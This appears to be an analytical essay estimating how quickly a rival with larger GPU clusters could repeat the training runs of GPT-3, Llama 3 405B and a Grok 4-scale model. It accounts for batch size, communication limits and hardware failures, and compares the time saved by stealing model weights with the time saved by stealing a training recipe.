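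GPT-3's batch size makes a two-hour run harder. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million. That is about 94,000 steps, so a two-hour run has to finish a step every 77 milliseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for the largest cluster that stays busy gives about 28,000 H100s for a model of GPT-3's size and depth, assuming engineers can split its 2,048-token sequences into pieces of about 600 tokens. If they have to keep the sequences whole, the number falls to about 8,000.

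Colossus is 7 to 24 times larger than that, so its chips would be idle for much of each step, waiting for data. The run would take between 1.8 and 3.1 hours if utilisation fell from Meta's MFU of 41% according to the cube-root and fourth-root rules.

Failures would add to this time. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, about the rate on Meta's Llama 3 cluster, Colossus would stop every 15 minutes, or 7 to 12 times during the run. If each restart took one minute, the total would be between 1.9 and 3.3 hours. If each took ten minutes, and some failed and had to begin again, the total would be 3.5 to 6 hours. A repeat of GPT-3 on Colossus would therefore probably take more than two hours, but it would still be at least fifty times faster than the original.

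### Llama 3 405B on larger clusters

The same method works for Llama 3 405B, whose recipe is much better documented. If the rival keeps Meta's batches of 16.8 million tokens, it has to take at least 930,000 sequential steps on any cluster, so dividing the work across a larger cluster means less time for each step.

| H100s | Days by simple division | Seconds left per step | Days if engineers can split sequences | Days if sequences stay whole | Days at 1.9× per doubling |
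|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 67 | 6.2 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 65,536 | 17 | 1.6 | 17 | 25 | 19 |
| 262,144 | 4.2 | 0.39 | 4.2 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The columns on splitting sequences use this model's communication limits of 262,000 H100s with split sequences and 19,000 with whole ones. Beyond those sizes, utilisation in the table falls as the fourth root of cluster size in the favourable case and as the cube root in the unfavourable one. Meta's early steps used smaller batches, which would add up to about 5%.

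The last column is extrapolated from the speed-up per doubling in the Llama benchmark, without using the theory. Its figures are close to those in the favourable case. At 1.53 times per doubling, the worst recent result for a different model, the three larger clusters would need 29, 12 and 5 days, slightly more than with whole sequences. The agreement is encouraging, but no benchmark has used many more than 11,000 chips, and the cluster in the last row is six doublings larger than Meta's.

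Meta's timings suggest longer runs. They imply that up to 0.9 seconds of each step did not shrink when Meta doubled its GPUs. If that time could not be reduced, the run would take 13 days on 262,144 GPUs and 11 days on a million. In the benchmark runs on newer chips, the fixed part was only about 0.2 seconds, which would shorten those times to 6 and 3 days. A rival that enlarged Meta's arrangement of chips would do much worse than one that designed a new arrangement for its own cluster.

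The rival could also use larger batches. According to formulas fitted to small models, quadrupling Meta's batch to 67 million tokens would take 26% more text but let four times as many chips stay busy. With whole sequences, this would cut the run on 262,144 GPUs from 10 days to about 8. Still larger batches would gain little more because of the extra text they need, and the best size, about five times Meta's, would shorten the run by 22%. A larger batch lengthens the run if the chips are already busy.

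The next table adds restarts, again assuming one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, including the hours that chips spend waiting for data. The favourable case assumes split sequences and one-minute restarts, and the unfavourable case assumes whole sequences and ten-minute restarts. The middle case assumes a 1.9-fold speedup per doubling and a three-minute stall for each failure, which is about what Meta's engineers estimate for their method of training through failures on 98,000 GPUs.

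| H100s | Favourable (days) | Middle (days) | Unfavourable (days) | What holds the run back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 67 | 68 | 71 | Number of chips |
| 65,536 | 17 | 20 | 33 | Number of chips, and communication in the unfavourable case |
| 262,144 | 4.6 | 7 | 26 | Restarts, unless they take only a minute |
| 1,048,576 | 2.2 | 4.5 | over 100 | Restarts |

On a million H100s, something would fail every three minutes. A ten-minute restart would almost never finish before the next failure, so the rival would complete the run sooner with most of the chips switched off. Under the unfavourable assumptions, the shortest possible run takes about 25 days, on a cluster of around 180,000 GPUs.

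The table's middle case gives 68 days for Meta's own cluster, while Meta's GPU-hours imply about 78. The table excludes time spent saving checkpoints, repeating lost work and stopping for planned changes, so its other figures may also be about 15% too low. With that correction, a competent rival with 260,000 H100s would need roughly eight days, and one that could not restart quickly would need about a month.

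Few organisations could try this, because a million H100s would draw about 2 gigawatts, compared with 300 megawatts for xAI's Colossus in March 2025. Newer chips make it easier because fewer are needed. Epoch AI's list of supercomputers includes a phase of Colossus 2, planned for 2026, with 550,000 GPUs that together match about 1.4 million H100s.

### A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Recent models are much harder to repeat quickly. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as 100 times larger than xAI's Grok 4 run, the largest at the time, which puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 200,000 H100s, that much computation would take 72 days at Meta's rate, or 98 days at an MFU of 30%. Part of it probably went into later training stages, so these times overstate how long pretraining would take.

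xAI has not published Grok 4's batch size or shape, so the communication limit needs a stand-in. With 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model of this size would have about 2 trillion parameters and train on about 41 trillion tokens. Scaling up Meta's batch by the published exponents gives 26 to 39 million tokens per batch and 1.0 to 1.6 million steps. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens, so these sizes are not extreme. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula then allows 1.4 to 2.1 million H100s to stay busy with split sequences, but only 100,000 to 150,000 with whole ones.

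The table compares a cluster equal to the original with two that have ten times its peak speed. One uses 2 million H100s, and the other uses 800,000 GPUs of the GB200 generation, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Both estimates for the larger clusters assume that each doubling of the number of chips makes the run 1.9 times as fast.

| Cluster | Days by simple division | Days after communication | With one-minute stalls | With three-minute stalls |
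|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s | 72 | 72 | 77 | 88 |
| 2 million H100s | 7.2 | 8.6 | 17 | 63 |
| 800,000 GB200 GPUs | 7.2 | 8.0 | 10 | 18 |

A rival with an equal cluster saves almost no time on the run itself, because it has to do the same computation on the same number of chips. It may lose fewer days to bugs and bad settings, but it still needs two and a half to three months.

Ten times the hardware cuts the run to between ten days and three weeks on the newer chips. At the slower benchmark rate, where each doubling of hardware makes training only 1.53 times faster, communication alone would stretch the run on 2 million H100s to 18 days. Restarts matter even more on a cluster of that size, because it would fail every 90 seconds.

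OpenAI's engineers also see failures as the main obstacle to larger runs. In an April 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5's training, chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian said he would most want fault tolerance for the next tenfold increase in scale. According to the transcript in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, he said GPT-4.5 was "at the edge of what we could keep up with" on the old software.

### Why quick repeats are mostly open for older models

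If the leading cluster keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a cluster ten times larger than today's largest will exist in about two and a half years. By simple division, a run that occupied the leading cluster for 72 days would take 29 days on the leading cluster a year later, 12 days after two years and 5 after three.

Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. These figures are for separate runs done in parallel, which avoids nearly all the limits on speeding up a single run.

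If one run could use the whole site, the arithmetic for GPT-4 would take about 1.3 days in Atlanta, and for Llama 3 a little over two days. Grok 4's would take about a month in Atlanta and three days in Wisconsin. The limits on communication and restarts would make the shorter times several times longer, as they do for Llama 3, but would add much less to Grok 4's month in Atlanta.

How quickly a rival could repeat a run depends more on the model's age than on the rival's skill. A company with one of the largest clusters of late 2025 could probably have repeated GPT-4 or Llama 3 within a week or two, but repeating Grok 4 would have taken more than a month. It would also have had to stop using those chips for its own next model.

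A past repeat shows the same dependence on hardware. Meta built OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3 in size and quality. It was published two years after GPT-3, but its training run on 992 GPUs took more than twice as long as GPT-3's. No developer appears to have published a timed repeat of its own frontier run on a larger cluster, which would be the most direct test of these estimates.

### What the recipe saves

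Knowing the recipe mainly shortens the preparation before a run. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the same OpenAI discussion, quotes the team as saying the project began about two years before the discussion and about a year before the training run. The notes contain transcription errors, but Lockwood's separate transcript also mentions "a number of very large de-risking runs", trial runs meant to expose problems before the real one. A rival that knows which settings worked can skip most of these trial runs.

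A rival can also avoid some of the trouble during the run by copying code that others have already corrected. OpenAI started training GPT-4.5 with unresolved problems, and the completion date on its status tracker at first implied a run of about two years. The estimate came down as engineers fixed the faults. One was a rare crash that occurred about once every hundred to a thousand steps. They traced it to a summation function in PyTorch, the open-source training software. According to the Deciphr AI notes, fixing it removed several faults that had looked unrelated.

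A rival could also save time by starting with a better data mix, though it would then be training a slightly different model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta changed its mix during training by raising the share of non-English and mathematical text, adding more recent web pages and cutting back text it had come to consider poor.

A published recipe helps a rival less than a stolen one, because papers leave things out and contain mistakes. Meta writes that it doubled the batch size from 4 million tokens after 252 million tokens of pretraining. That is only about 60 steps, well within the 8,000 steps over which it raised the learning rate. The figure may be a misprint for 252 billion, which would be about 60,000 steps. Without Meta's code, a rival would have to guess or test which is right.

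OpenAI's staff have said that repeating a model is easier than training it the first time. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports that Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, suggested that five to ten people could now redo GPT-4, while GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. Paino's example was GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's quality that OpenAI trained with methods from the GPT-4.5 project. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, added that merely knowing someone else has succeeded makes a task "immensely easier".

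This testimony suggests that a rival would need far fewer engineers than the original developer, as long as it trains at a scale its software already handles. Neither man said how many days a repeat of GPT-4 would take, and a team of ten still has to wait for the chips to finish the run. GPT-4o is also not a strict repeat, since OpenAI used newer methods to reach a similar result.

### What the recipe does not save

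A fast repeat is difficult because it means running an old recipe on many more chips than its developers used. Tootoonchian said OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4, partly because no single cluster was large enough and the run had to span several. A rival repeating Llama 3 on 262,144 GPUs would face the same kind of problem. It would know the right learning rate but would still have to work out how to keep 16 times as many GPUs working together as the original run used.

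Setting up the cluster also takes far longer than the run. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Fortune* that xAI had brought Colossus online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 and aimed to double it within months. R&D World puts the time to assemble all 200,000 GPUs at under a year, after xAI had rejected construction quotes of 18 to 24 months. Along the way, xAI's engineers dealt with mismatched firmware, tangled network cables and stray bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. A rival can leave this time out only if its cluster already trains other models.

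New chips fail often at first, as OpenAI's engineers also reported, and this is a particular problem for a short run. A developer can make up for a bad first two weeks over three months, but a one-week run on a new cluster would fall entirely within that period. The restart estimates above would then be too low, because they use the average failure rate over 54 days of Meta's run. If failures came twice as often, the middle case for 262,144 GPUs would rise from about 7 days to 9.

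The recipe's settings also depend on the batch size. Meta lowered the learning rate along a fixed curve over 1.2 million steps, so a rival that doubled the batch would need a new curve and a new peak. The usual rules multiply the rate by either 2 or about 1.4. Engineers can test this on small models while they prepare the cluster, but a setting that works there may still fail on a large model. Keeping Meta's batch sizes avoids that risk but gives up a saving of about two days out of ten in the whole-sequence case, so a cautious rival might well accept the slower run.

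After pretraining, the rival still has to evaluate the model and train it to follow instructions. Epoch AI expects developers to spend much of their future computing power on generating synthetic training text and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Both are easier to spread over more chips than pretraining. Ample hardware should therefore shorten some of the later work, but not the time people need to check results and decide what to change.

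### Stealing the weights or stealing the recipe

A thief who takes the finished weights doesn't need to repeat the run. Llama 3 405B occupies about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, which would take 11 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Someone who takes only the recipe and the data has to repeat the training computation, so stolen weights save roughly the time needed for the repeat run and the later stages. That time depends mostly on the thief's hardware.

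| Thief's cluster | Pretraining time saved, Llama 3 405B | Pretraining time saved, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H100s | about 18 months | about 19 years |
| 16,384 H100s | 2 to 3 months | about 2.5 years |
| 200,000 H100s or more | 1 to 4 weeks | 2.5 to 3 months |

At 19 years, such a thief could not repeat the run at all, so stealing the weights is its only way to get the model. For a company with one of the world's largest clusters, theft would save a few weeks on a model from 2024, which may not be worth the risk. With a current model, it would save about three months of pretraining, and the company could use its whole cluster for other work during that time.

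Having the training recipe would save a rival preparation time. OpenAI spent about a year preparing GPT-4.5 before the run started, much longer than a rival would need to repeat a run of Grok 4's size on an equal cluster. Stolen weights can be adapted and studied, but they reveal little about how to train the next model. With the recipe and plenty of chips, a rival could train the same model in a few months and start on its successor from the same point as the original developer.
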